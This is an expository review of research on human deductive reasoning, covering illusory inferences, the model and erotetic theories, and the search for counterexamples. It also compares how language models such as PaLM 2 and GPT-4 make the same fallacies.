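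Luca Bonatti and David O'Brien, who favor formal rules, suggested that people suppose each premise in turn and see what follows, a strategy that suits premises joined by "and" but not by "or". This predicts errors on some control problems that people solve easily. In one problem, people are told that only one of two premises is true, "some B are not A" or "some A are B", and asked whether it is possible that some A are not B. The conclusion follows from neither premise, so the strategy should lead to "no", but 95% of people in the first experiment correctly said yes before any instructions.

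The case for illusions is weaker when the premises contain "if". Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) gave people these premises: if there is a king in the hand then there is an ace, or else if there isn't a king then there is an ace; and there is a king. Everyone concluded that there was an ace. On the older model theory, which agreed with standard logic, exactly one of the conditionals is false, and a conditional is false only when its *if*-clause is true and its other clause is false, so there is no ace whichever conditional is false.

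Supporters of the suppositional theory, which holds that people judge a conditional by supposing that its *if*-clause is true, deny that "ace" is an error. They argue that if there is a king and an ace, the first conditional is true and the second doesn't apply, so only one is true, as the problem requires. This argument seems hard to reject under the revised model theory, which also holds that cases where the *if*-clause is false don't help to decide whether a conditional is true.

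Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos (2024), in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, compared the two theories by changing the wording. "A only if C" rules out the same case as "if A then C", but earlier experiments suggest that people begin with two models of it, one with both A and C and one with neither. The model theory therefore predicts that, for "only if", people will answer that there may or may not be an ace. In three experiments, participants tended to give that answer for "only if", whereas for "if" they tended to answer that there was an ace. The model theory also predicted that "if and only if" would work like "if", but participants chose the two answers about equally often. The suppositional theory had made no explicit prediction about "only if", so Espino and colleagues had to supply one.

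Problems that contain only "or" and "and" are better evidence because they avoid the dispute. Even so, people who accept that these answers are wrong could blame carelessness. *Illusions in Reasoning* (2017) responds to philosophers who hold that the principles of human reasoning are impeccable and that mistakes are momentary lapses. Lapses should produce scattered mistakes, but most people make the same mistake on these problems.

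### One layout out of several

People can also go wrong by leaving out whole possibilities. Suppose a Porsche is parked to the left of a Dodge, and the Porsche is also to the left of a Ferrari. Two layouts fit:

- Porsche, Dodge, Ferrari
- Porsche, Ferrari, Dodge

Most people build the layout with the Ferrari on the right. They have already placed the Porsche and the Dodge side by side, and they put the Ferrari in the first free space that fits the description. The other layout would require them to move the Dodge. Their layout makes it seem to follow that the Dodge is to the left of the Ferrari, but that conclusion is not valid.

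Psychologists call the layout people tend to build first the preferred model. In *Preferred and Alternative Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning*, Rauh, Hagen and colleagues (2005) found that when several layouts were possible, reasoners constructed only one, and that inferences that fit the preferred layout were easier than those that fit another. Ragni and Knauff (2013) described a program that constructs the preferred layout in *A theory and a computational model of spatial reasoning with preferred mental models*, and Ragni and Brüssow built a similar account into ACT-R, a general simulation of human thinking. The next section covers whether people then look for a second layout.

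Such a program makes the theory more precise because its rule for placing each object fixes the predicted model, and therefore the predicted error, in advance. If the theory said only that people build one model, a theorist could pick whichever model fit the results. The rule also explains why people who reason separately reach the same invalid conclusion.

### Premises as questions

A simpler illusion has led to a rival explanation. In a problem from Clare Walsh and Johnson-Laird, participants are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is at the window, peering into the garden. They then learn that Jane is kneeling by the fire, and are asked whether she must be looking at the TV. The correct answer is no, because Jane could be kneeling with her eyes shut while Mark peers into the garden, but only about 10% of participants gave it.

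According to the model theory, the intuitive model of Mark doesn't include Jane. When people learn that she is kneeling, they treat her absence from that model as if it meant she wasn't kneeling. They therefore eliminate the possibility with Mark, which leaves the one in which Jane is looking at the TV.

Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013), in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, explain the mistake differently. "Erotetic" means "concerning questions". In their theory, people treat a premise with "or" as a question about which alternative is true, and the next premise as the strongest possible answer to it. An open question is uncomfortable, so people settle it too early.

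Here is a problem of the same kind. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In one experiment 60% said yes. The erotetic theory explains this in three steps:

1. The first premise raises a question: is it Mary's ace with someone else's king, or John's queen with someone else's jack?
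2. "Sally has a king" matches part of the first alternative and nothing in the second. The reasoner takes it as a complete answer and drops the second alternative.
3. Mary has an ace in the only remaining alternative, so it seems to follow that she has one.

The reasoner avoids this mistake by first asking whether Sally has a king. The question divides the second alternative into a case in which she has one and a case in which she doesn't. When the reasoner then learns that Sally has a king, the king case and the first alternative both remain possible, so Mary may or may not have an ace. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that someone who always asks such questions will reason validly by the standards of classical logic.

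Johnson-Laird and Ragni describe the erotetic theory as a version of their own, and Koralus and Mascarenhas also use mental models to represent premises. Both theories hold that people list alternatives and lose some of them, but they disagree about why. Changing the order of the premises could help decide between them. In the erotetic theory, people treat one premise as a question and a later one as its answer, so putting "Sally has a king" first should reduce the error.

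Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, tested this with two groups of 120 people recruited online. In one problem, participants read that a hand of cards had an ace with a queen, or else a king with a ten, and then that it had a king. They had to write what, if anything, followed. With the premises in this order, 90% to 94% drew the predicted wrong conclusion, which here was that the hand had a ten. With the premises reversed, 81% to 84% did. On control problems, 13% to 14% drew any invalid conclusion.

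The reduction supports the erotetic theory, but more than four in five people still made the mistake when the supposed answer came before the question. Mascarenhas and Koralus suggest that these people reread the premises in the other order, though they did not test this. They also argue that the model theory's procedure for combining models gives the same result in either order, but concede that the theory's supporters could revise the procedure. Supporters could propose, for example, that people who already have a king in mind add it to both possibilities as they build them. This would resemble the model theory's explanation of why modus tollens is easier when "not B" comes first, but they would be making the change to fit a known result.

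The erotetic theory also predicts errors with "some", which it treats like a long "or". "Some pilot writes poems" means that this pilot does, or that one does, and so on. Mascarenhas and Koralus gave 977 people problems with unfamiliar terms. For example, given that some firmicute produces endospores and that Clostridium is a firmicute, does it follow that Clostridium produces endospores? About 40% wrongly said yes, and fewer did when the premises came in the reverse order. In a preliminary study, people were more willing to infer that a pilot named John wrote poems than that a student named John smoked, probably because they thought students unlikely to smoke. Knowledge thus affects how readily people think of the alternatives, as it does in the model theory.

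### The same errors in language models

If language models also lose track of alternatives, they should make these errors too. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now outdated, on 61 logic, probability and decision problems from the erotetic theory. When the models were asked what followed, the share of answers that were predicted human errors rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4.

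The later models were more likely than GPT-3 to produce human errors in their own answers, but hardly more likely to endorse those errors when asked whether the predicted conclusion followed. GPT-3 endorsed a predicted error on 18% of the 61 problems, GPT-3.5 on 23% and GPT-4 on 20%. GPT-4 also endorsed more correct conclusions than the other two.

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test focused on logic. They used a program based on the erotetic theory to generate 383 problems, each with a predicted wrong answer, and gave them to 38 language models. They put the problems into 12 invented settings so that the models could not have memorized them. In one, an alchemist reports that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects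 spirits, and then adds that the dust does grant immortality. The tempting but invalid conclusion is that the mercury affects spirits.

For each language model, Richardson and colleagues worked out what share of its wrong answers were the predicted ones:

share = (wrong answers that the theory predicts) ÷ (all wrong answers)

Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, tended to have a higher share. The rank correlation was 0.360 (p = 0.0265), so the ratings explained only a small part of the differences between models. The pattern also held for the 19 models with estimates of the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.489).

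Despite this higher share, the researchers found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the proportion of all its answers that were predicted errors. Better-rated models were not more often correct either. On average, the 38 models were right 41% of the time, ranging from 19% to 92%. An answer counted as correct if it followed logically from the premises, so merely repeating a premise would have counted.

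Reversing the premises corrected 68% of the errors by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 50% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20% of those by Google's Gemma 3, and the effect was significant for most models. In people, reversal removed only about a tenth of the errors. The comparison is rough, because the language models' figures include only problems that they had already got wrong. The models might have corrected some of these by chance on a second attempt, even without the reversal.

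The order effect in language models could also have a cause unrelated to questions and answers. The usual kind of network reads text in one direction, so its representation of a word can depend on earlier words but not later ones. When "there is a king" comes first, the network can use it while processing each alternative. When it comes last, the network has already processed the alternatives without it. This design could therefore produce an order effect like the one in people, whatever causes the effect in people.

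The study is weaker evidence about current systems, because all its models date from April 2025 or earlier and few were reasoning models. The reasoning models were limited to 2,400 tokens of thinking, or roughly 1,800 words, and the prompt asked every model to be succinct. Working through all the alternatives takes space, so the limit may have prevented some correct answers. The results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, also suggest that reasoning models do better. Reversal removed half of its errors, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only Claude's result was significant, so o1-mini must have made far fewer errors before the reversal. The language models that now prove difficult theorems would probably solve most of these problems given time to think, though they might still make the errors in quick answers.

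More recent work has found another human-like mistake in language models. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reported that most of the models tested were more prone than people to see relationships that weren't there, in two tasks about correlations and one about conspiracy beliefs. This error differs from an illusory inference, in which people overlook a possibility that the premises allow or accept one that the premises rule out.

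An experimenter could easily test for preferred layouts by asking a language model to arrange the Porsche, the Dodge and the Ferrari, but the result would be hard to interpret. A language model that has written "Porsche, Dodge" can add the Ferrari only at the end unless it starts the row again, so it would tend to produce the human layout because it writes from left to right. Asking whether the Dodge must be to the left of the Ferrari, without letting the language model write out a row, would be more informative.

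These errors are hard to explain mainly because language models learn from text written by people who make the same errors. Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have trained on more faulty human reasoning, or that later training makes their reasoning converge, but they make no claim about the mechanism. Because the settings were invented, the models could not have memorized the answers, but they may have learned a habit of drawing this type of conclusion.

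Koralus and Wang-Maścianica propose that a system that learned to reason from mostly correct human examples would also acquire the fallacies, because in the erotetic theory the same process produces both correct inferences and fallacies. Researchers could test this by training a small network on text that contains only valid inferences. If the network still dropped alternatives too early, copying human mistakes could not be the reason.

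## The search for counterexamples

In the model theory, a reasoner who has drawn a conclusion from a single model next looks for a counterexample by changing the model while keeping the premises true. If the conclusion fails in the changed model, the reasoner has to weaken or drop it. Johnson-Laird (1985) attributed fallacies to people's failure to search systematically, which he explained by the limits of working memory. Psychologists disagree about whether people routinely search at all.

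### How mReasoner arrives at "nothing follows"

*Reasoning About Properties* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2021) describes a program, mReasoner, that carries out the search step by step. Suppose that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists. It does not follow that some artists are chemists, because the bakers who are artists may be different people from the bakers who are chemists.

The program first stores the meaning of each premise. "Some artists are bakers" requires at least one person who is both. The program keeps these meanings apart from its models, so that whenever it changes a model it can check that the premises are still true. It then builds a small model, in which each row is a person and a blank leaves a property open:

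| | | |
|---|---|---|
| artist | baker | chemist |
| artist | baker | |
| artist | | |

The program uses two rules of thumb to draw a conclusion. Neither premise is negative and at least one contains "some", so the conclusion should have the form "some ... are ...". The premises run from artists to bakers and from bakers to chemists, so the conclusion should run from artists to chemists. "Some artists are chemists" is true in the model because the person in the top row is both. If the program stops here, it gives this wrong answer, as most people do.

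If it goes on, it splits the person in the top row into two people:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| artist | baker | |
| | baker | chemist |
| artist | baker | |
| artist | | |

Both premises are still true, but nobody here needs to be both an artist and a chemist. The program has no conclusion weaker than "some" to try, so it answers that nothing follows.

Besides splitting a person, the program can make two other changes. It can add a person. From "all bakers are artists" and "all bakers are chemists", it first concludes that all artists are chemists. Adding an artist who is neither a baker nor a chemist refutes that, so the program concludes instead that some artists are chemists, which is valid as long as there is a baker. It can also move a property from one person to another. If no artists are bakers and no bakers are chemists, the first model might contain a separate artist, baker and chemist,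 which suggests that no artists are chemists. Making the artist a chemist too refutes this while keeping both premises true.

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird based the three changes on an experiment in which people worked out syllogisms with cut-out shapes. They don't know the order in which people try the changes.

The program has four settings, and the last column of the table gives the values that best matched people's answers in the six experiments of the 2012 comparison of syllogism theories.

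| Setting | What it controls | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Average number of people in the first model | 3.0 |
| Atypicality | Chance of drawing on every kind of person the premises allow, not only typical ones | 0.4 |
| Search | Chance of looking for a counterexample | 0.6 |
| Reconclude | Chance of trying a weaker conclusion after finding one | 1.0 |

With these values, the program's answers correlated with people's at r = 0.80 across all 64 pairs of premises and nine possible responses. It answered "nothing follows" somewhat more often than people did.

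A reasoner could also settle the problem about the artists by checking every possible situation. Three properties allow eight kinds of person, such as an artist who bakes but is not a chemist. A syllogism depends only on which kinds exist, so there are 2⁸ = 256 situations to check. The two premises are true in 160 of them, and in 16 of those no artist is a chemist. Someone who picked at random from the 160 would find a counterexample about one time in ten. The program finds one in a single step because it changes the person who made the conclusion true.

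### Signs of a search in people

In a rule theory such as Rips's, people answer "it doesn't follow" when they look for a proof, fail to find one and give up. They can never be sure that they didn't miss a proof, whereas a counterexample would show that none exists.

In *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning*, Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999) investigated whether people look for counterexamples without being told to. They asked 20 Princeton undergraduates to think aloud while judging eight inferences about quantities, and gave them paper to write or draw on. In one problem, more than half of a group of visitors speak English, more than half speak French and more than half speak German. It doesn't follow that at least one visitor speaks all three, because there could be three visitors who each speak a different two of the languages.

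Every student produced at least one counterexample, and they typically drew the groups with as little overlap as possible. Together, they called an inference invalid 69 times and were right 62 times. They produced a counterexample in 58% of the 69 cases and claimed that one was possible in another 10%. The recordings didn't show how they reached the remaining judgments.

Five of the eight inferences were invalid. The 20 students failed to reject these 38 times out of 100, but wrongly rejected the valid ones only 7 times out of 60. A search for counterexamples that often stops too early would produce this pattern. People who looked for proofs and sometimes lacked the necessary rule should have made the opposite mistake, rejecting valid inferences. But no mental logic theory had rules for "more than half", so the experiment tested the rule theories on inferences they had never claimed to cover.

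Johnson-Laird and Hasson's *Counterexamples in sentential reasoning* (2003) reports three experiments on inferences that depend on "or" and similar words. A conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises may either contradict them or be compatible with them. Given "there is a triangle or a star, or both", the conclusion "there is neither" contradicts the premise. "There are both" is compatible with it but doesn't follow, since there might be only a triangle. The model theory predicts that people will find the compatible conclusion harder to reject, because it holds in one of their models and they need another model to refute it.

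Johnson-Laird (2010) reports that people correctly rejected 92% of the conclusions that contradicted the premises and 74% of those that were compatible with the premises but did not follow from them. They used a counterexample for 51% of the compatible conclusions and 21% of the contradictory ones, where they tended simply to point out the contradiction. Using counterexamples correlated with accuracy.

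These percentages come from written justifications, and a person can write a justification after reaching a verdict some other way. A group that wrote no justifications did no better or worse and took about as long, so the writing probably didn't change how people reasoned. But this doesn't show that the justifications describe that reasoning. One participant never mentioned a counterexample but said that necessary information was missing, which sounds more like someone who had looked for a proof.

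Brain imaging offers some independent support. In one study, participants read that a room held five students, of whom at least three were joggers, at least three were writers and at least three were dancers, and had to decide whether any student must be all three. Problems like this, which call for a counterexample, activated the front of the right hemisphere, while easy inferences did not. Even hard arithmetic problems based on the same premises didn't activate that area, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Other imaging studies of reasoning have not found activity there. Johnson-Laird suggests that they may not have included problems that need a counterexample.

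### Stopping at a believable conclusion

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992) concluded that people don't build alternative models to search for counterexamples if their first model already gives them a believable conclusion.

Johnson-Laird describes an experiment that suggests the same thing. Participants learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen were wine-drinkers. When "Italians" replaced "wine-drinkers", very few concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, and most said that nothing definite followed. The two problems have the same form and the same counterexample, in which none of the gourmets who drink wine, or who are Italian, are Frenchmen.

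According to the model account, the absurd conclusion prompted people to look for a second model. But they could have rejected it just because it was absurd and, having no other conclusion to offer, answered that nothing followed. Both processes lead to the same answer, so the experimenters would have had to ask for the counterexample to tell them apart.

### Doubts about a routine search

Most of the evidence that people produce counterexamples comes from tasks in which they judged a given conclusion. Neth and Johnson-Laird suspected that judging a given conclusion prompts people to search for counterexamples more readily than drawing their own does. Much of the evidence that people don't routinely search for them comes from syllogisms.

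Thad Polk and Allen Newell (1995) explained reasoning about syllogisms with representations much like mental models, but without a search for counterexamples. They argued that adding one would do little, if anything, to explain why some people reason better than others. In *Falsifying mental models*, Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999) ran four experiments to test directly whether people search for counterexamples. In the first, they asked participants which alternative conclusions they had considered. The results gave little support to the idea that people routinely try to falsify their first conclusion. However, people may not notice or remember everything they considered, so this kind of question could miss a quick search.

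Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *Strategies in syllogistic reasoning*, reported four experiments and a computer model of syllogistic reasoning. They showed that people can search for counterexamples to syllogisms when prompted, so ordinary reasoners have some idea of what a counterexample is. This finding doesn't settle whether people search unprompted, which was Polk and Newell's question.

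People may differ in their ability to generate alternative models. Newstead, Thompson and Handley found in *Generating alternatives* that some people never get past their first model of a syllogism while others do. They also measured this ability separately from the reasoning task, so the explanation isn't circular.

To study individual differences, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird fitted the program mReasoner to each of the 20 people in the 1978 study by Johnson-Laird and Steedman. The best-fitting search values ranged from 0.4 to 1.0, so turning the search off never gave the best fit. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. The participants fell into three groups, and Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe the weakest group as intuitive reasoners and the strongest as deliberative ones.

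The settings only partly support that description. The middle and strongest groups had the same search value, 0.8, and differed mainly in the size of their first models, which averaged 3 people for the middle group and 4.5 for the strongest. The weakest group's search value is 0.4 in the article's text but 0.6 in the table. This group's models were also the smallest, with two people, both typical. Much of the difference in ability therefore seems to come from the first model, a conclusion closer to Polk and Newell's position than the labels suggest.

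The search value is also a problematic measure of searching, because mReasoner reaches "nothing follows" by finding a counterexample. Anyone who often gives that answer will get a high search value, however they arrived at it. The 20 participants gave it 45% of the time, compared with 30% in the other studies. Quayle and Ball (2001), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Syllogistic Reasoning*, propose a version of the model theory that has no falsification step, in which models differ in how much they leave uncertain. On this kind of account, a person could answer "nothing follows" because their model leaves too much uncertain, without building a second one.

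Santamaria, Byrne and Espino, in *Counterexample availability*, ask whether the search for counterexamples is automatic or a deliberate strategy. The evidence suggests that it is a strategy. People search more when they have a conclusion to test, a reason to doubt it and paper to draw on, and some hardly search at all. Markovits (2014), in *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*, argues that conscious reasoning, unlike intuition, always rests on the idea that a counterexample makes an argument invalid. He points out that varied performance doesn't refute this claim, provided that people come closer to the norm when conditions improve. This seems a fair reading of the experiments, but it implies that people can search for counterexamples but often don't.

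### PaLM 2 and the missing answer

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used mReasoner to look for signs of a search in language models. They tested four sizes of Google's now outdated PaLM 2 and compared its answers with those of 139 people. Each person had answered all 64 syllogisms, choosing between eight conclusions and "nothing follows". For PaLM 2, they made 1,920 problems by filling in every syllogism with 30 sets of unrelated nouns, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. The prompt listed the nine answers in random order and asked PaLM 2 to think step by step. They collected 30 responses of up to 75 tokens to each problem.

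On the 27 syllogisms that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best language model about three-quarters of the time. The two largest models both beat people, although the largest did slightly worse than the second largest. The syllogisms that the models got wrong were also hard for people, but some that were hard for people were easier for the models. For example, given "some bakers are artists" and "no bakers are chemists", people did barely better than guessing, while the two largest models did much better.

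Given another pair of premises, that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% gave the correct answer, which is that some chemists are not artists. All four language models also did very badly on this pair, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

The order of the terms also affected both people and models. When the premises run from artists to bakers and from bakers to chemists, people favor conclusions that start with artists. When the premises run the other way, they favor conclusions that start with chemists. All four models did the same, somewhat more strongly than people. In mReasoner, this effect comes from the rule of thumb that puts the terms in the order they entered the mental model, without any search. A language model could pick up the same habit from the order in which people write.

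To test whether language models search for counterexamples, Eisape and colleagues ran mReasoner with 1,296 combinations of its settings and kept the 923 runs that finished in time. For each run, they recorded how often it gave each of the eight conclusions to each of the 27 syllogisms, a profile of 216 numbers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the profiles differed most. One direction accounted for 77% of the variation and depended mainly on the search setting. On this scale, the larger language models lay closer to the runs with more search. They concluded that language models become more deliberative as they get larger.

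Searching for counterexamples also makes mReasoner more accurate, so the larger models might have looked deliberative only because they were right more often. Eisape and colleagues checked this by comparing only the mistakes. The larger PaLM 2 models still resembled the mReasoner runs with more search. In a replication with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the trend disappeared after this correction, so it may be peculiar to PaLM 2.

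The other 37 syllogisms, for which the right answer is "nothing follows", are a bigger problem for this conclusion. People are reluctant to give this answer, but the language models almost never gave it, so their accuracy on these problems was close to 0%. Yet a search for counterexamples should produce this answer more often than any other. The analysis left out these 37 syllogisms and did not count "nothing follows" as a response, so it compared language models with mReasoner only on problems where a search can at most replace one definite conclusion with another. On the 37 it left out, the language models behaved like a version of mReasoner that never searches for counterexamples.

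The procedure may have understated the language models' abilities. A limit of 75 tokens leaves room for about 55 words, hardly enough to state a conclusion, describe a counterexample and explain what it shows. In trials with one of the smaller models, accuracy rose slightly as the limit went from 50 to 100 tokens. The scoring was also a problem because it required the exact wording of one of the nine answers, so "we can't tell" didn't count as "nothing follows". A response that stated a conclusion in order to refute it could be scored as accepting it.

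Eisape and colleagues also asked about one conclusion at a time and compared the probabilities that the language model gave to "valid" and "invalid". If it favored "invalid" for all eight conclusions, they scored the answer as "nothing follows". PaLM 2 gave that answer to a substantial proportion of the syllogisms. So the language models, like people, seemed more likely to reject a conclusion when given one to evaluate. But the method allowed no written reasoning, so any search for counterexamples would have happened inside the network, where the experiment could not detect it.

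### A good fit without a search

The argument from PaLM 2 assumes that a system probably searches if its answers look like those of a program that does. A much smaller network shows why this assumption is unsafe. In *AI Mental Models*, Laurence Anthony trained a network with 635 parameters to predict how often people give each of the nine responses to each syllogism. The data came from the 2012 comparison that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird used to test mReasoner.

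The network has two separate pathways that read the same description of the premises. One represents intuition and is deliberately weak. The other represents deliberation and combines five small internal states in proportions that depend on the syllogism. Anthony trained the network on four-fifths of the syllogisms and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each syllogism had been in the test set. For comparison, he trained a plain network without separate pathways.

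| System | Adjustable numbers | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| mReasoner | 4 | 0.80 |
| Plain network | 2,505 | 0.71 |
| Intuition pathway | 165 | 0.73 |
| Deliberation pathway | 470 | 0.82 |

Anthony notes that the figures are not directly comparable, because he tested his networks on syllogisms they had not seen, while the best mReasoner result comes from fitting the program to all 64. The deliberation pathway did significantly better than the intuition pathway, but its lead over the plain network could be due to chance (p = 0.19).

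The deliberation pathway improved most on "nothing follows", where the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.71. The pathway never receives the intuition pathway's output, so it has no first conclusion to test, and it builds no alternative models. Anthony uses "deliberation" only as an analogy. Because the network can predict how often people will say "nothing follows" without searching for counterexamples, mReasoner's success at predicting those answers is weak evidence that people do so.

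mReasoner still has advantages as a theory. It has four settings, each with a psychological meaning, while the network has hundreds of numbers that nobody chose. The same program also simulates judgments about what is possible and whether statements are consistent, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.85 on five further sets of data. Anthony's network only predicts responses to syllogisms. Breadth and economy are good reasons to prefer a theory, but they don't show that each step in the program corresponds to a step in people's heads.

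### Checking, backtracking and textbook rules

The two restrictions that make the PaLM 2 results hard to interpret don't apply to reasoning models. These models can generate thousands of tokens, and their training rewards them for discarding a tempting wrong answer. Their chains of thought often contain a proposed answer, then a doubt about it, then a return to an earlier step.

In a chain of thought, the distinctive sign of the search that the model theory describes would be that the language model describes a particular case, such as one baker who is an artist and another who is a chemist, and then withdraws a conclusion that fails in it. Checking that each line follows from earlier ones isn't enough, because that can be done without looking for a counterexample. Backtracking doesn't distinguish the theories either, since a program that looks for proofs by formal rules also has to abandon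 one route and try another.

Even perfect accuracy on the 37 invalid syllogisms wouldn't show that a language model searches for counterexamples. Textbooks of traditional logic state that nothing follows from two premises that both begin with "some", or from two negative premises. These two rules cover 28 of the 37 pairs, including the one about artists, bakers and chemists. A language model has very likely met both rules in its training text, and it could apply them to the form of the premises without considering any possibilities, which would be purely formal reasoning. The other nine pairs, such as "all artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", would make a better test, though further textbook rules cover those too.

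Belief bias is just as ambiguous. The older language models that Lampinen and colleagues tested tended to accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. A model that stops searching for counterexamples as soon as the conclusion looks plausible would show this bias, but so would a model that never searches and favors plausible sentences.

In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, newer language models wrote faulty proof steps and then rejected them, which suggests a gap between producing an argument and judging one. A model with this gap can spot an error without being able to describe a case that makes the conclusion false, so a test of whether models search for counterexamples should require them to produce one.

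### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mathematics provides such a test, because a single counterexample refutes a conjecture. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, examined which of the most-discussed open problems AI systems had resolved, and how. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that human mathematicians had achieved over the past decade. The analysis found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

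These results show that AI systems can produce counterexamples, including ones that specialists had failed to find. The similar proportions are weak evidence that these systems work as people do, because how often a solver finds a counterexample depends on how many of the conjectures are false. Two equally skilled solvers working on similar problems would have similar proportions even if their methods had nothing in common.

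A counterexample also doesn't show whether someone found it by reasoning or by enumeration. Pierre de Fermat believed that 2³² + 1 was prime. Leonhard Euler showed that it is divisible by 641, after working out that any prime factor must be one more than a multiple of 64, which left few candidates to try. Euler himself made a false conjecture, that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to run through the possibilities and found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

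An AI system can use all these methods. It can write a program that tests millions of candidates, adapt a construction from an old paper, or try to prove the conjecture, find where the proof fails and build a counterexample from the gap. Working from a failed proof is closest to the search in the model theory, because it starts from a specific failure and changes as little as necessary. Testing millions of candidates is a search for counterexamples in the logician's sense, but it has almost nothing to do with mental models, which are supposed to be few and small. A record of the candidates that a system rejected would help to tell these methods apart. Enumeration leaves a long list in some fixed order, while a search that alters one model at a time leaves a short series of near misses, each differing from the one before in a single respect.

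## The number of models and the limits of working memory

A person who looks for a counterexample has to keep in mind at least two models, the one that suggested the conclusion and one that might refute it. Working memory is limited, so the model theory predicts that inferences requiring more models take longer and produce more errors, especially in people with less working memory. Gómez-Veiga, Vila Chaves and colleagues (2018), in *A New Look to a Classic Issue*, call the link between the number of models and difficulty the theory's fundamental prediction. Formal-rule theories instead predict difficulty from the number of steps in a proof, so psychologists have looked for problems on which the two theories' predictions differ.

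### One layout or two

Byrne and Johnson-Laird published the best-known attempt in 1989, using problems about objects on a table. The following problem allows only one layout. The cup is to the right of the plate, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the knife is in front of the spoon, and the saucer is in front of the cup. Is the knife to the left or the right of the saucer?

Now suppose that the plate is to the right of the cup, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the knife is in front of the spoon, and the saucer is in front of the plate. Nothing relates the spoon to the cup, so two layouts fit:

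| Problem | Back row | Front row |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | spoon, plate, cup | knife, gap, saucer |
| Two layouts | spoon, cup, plate | knife, gap, saucer |
| | cup, spoon, plate | gap, knife, saucer |

The knife is to the left of the saucer in every layout, so both problems have the same answer. Johnson-Laird argues that someone who reasons by formal rules should find the two-layout problem easier, because a premise already states the relation they need, between the spoon and the plate. In the one-layout problem, they first have to derive that the spoon is to the left of the cup.

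People found the two-layout problem harder. In one of the 1989 experiments, they solved 70% of the one-layout problems and 46% of the two-layout problems, according to *Mental Model Theory versus the Inference Rule Approach in relational reasoning* (Van der Henst, 2002). Other researchers found the same difference in problems about the order of events. Rips objected that the first premise of the two-layout problem is irrelevant and might sidetrack people, but Walter Schaeken and colleagues later found the difference even when every premise was relevant.

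Van der Henst made the stronger objection that Johnson-Laird assumes a reasoner with rules knows which premises to ignore, while a reasoner with models does not. People can't tell in advance which premises will matter, whichever method they use, so a reasoner with rules might derive every relation they can. Van der Henst did this for both problems and needed seven steps for each. In the two-layout problem, though, two of the results were alternatives, such as "the cup is to the left of the knife or the knife is to the left of the cup". These take up more memory, so the two-layout problem would be harder for a reasoner with rules too. Conversely, a reasoner with models who ignored the cup would need only one layout.

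This objection seems right, although it relies on rules for handling alternatives that rule theorists had not proposed for these problems. The gap between 70% and 46% therefore fits the model theory without ruling out formal rules.

### Teaching people to draw the layouts

If people fail because they lose track of layouts, teaching them to draw every layout should help. Schaeken, Breugelmans and Janssens (2014), in *Spatial Reasoning*, tested this on 48 psychology students. One group watched an instructor draw all the layouts for two practice problems. Another learned the rule that an object to the left of a second one is also to the left of everything on the second one's right. A third had no training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for problems whose two layouts disagree, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

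| Training | One layout | Two layouts that agree | Two layouts that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 58 | 54 |
| Drawing layouts | 94 | 83 | 77 |
| Rule | 88 | 48 | 75 |

Drawing helped with both kinds of two-layout problem, while the rule helped only when the layouts disagreed. However, the lesson on the rule may have been misleading. The instructor showed that the rule didn't apply to one practice problem, whose answer was "you cannot know". The rule also doesn't apply when the layouts agree, but those problems have a definite answer.

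The researchers also tested 179 children aged nine and eleven, who chose from a list of answers. Children have less working memory than adults, so under the model theory we would expect a larger gap between one-layout and two-layout problems than in adults. But the children were right 69% of the time both on one-layout problems and on two-layout problems whose layouts agreed. When the layouts disagreed, they were right only 41% of the time, and untrained nine-year-olds only 12%.

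Most likely, many of the children built only their preferred layout, which gives the right answer whenever the layouts agree. Adults may do worse on these problems than on one-layout problems because they notice the second layout and then lose track, or wrongly conclude that the answer can't be determined. If so, extra models make a problem harder only for people who try to build them, and someone with very little working memory may be unaffected.

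### "Can" and "must"

Another test asks different questions about the same premises. Victoria Bell and Johnson-Laird used problems about one-on-one basketball, which only two people can play at a time. Suppose that if Alan is in the game then Betty is, and if Cheryl is in the game then David is not. One question is whether Betty *can* be in the game, and the other is whether she *must* be.

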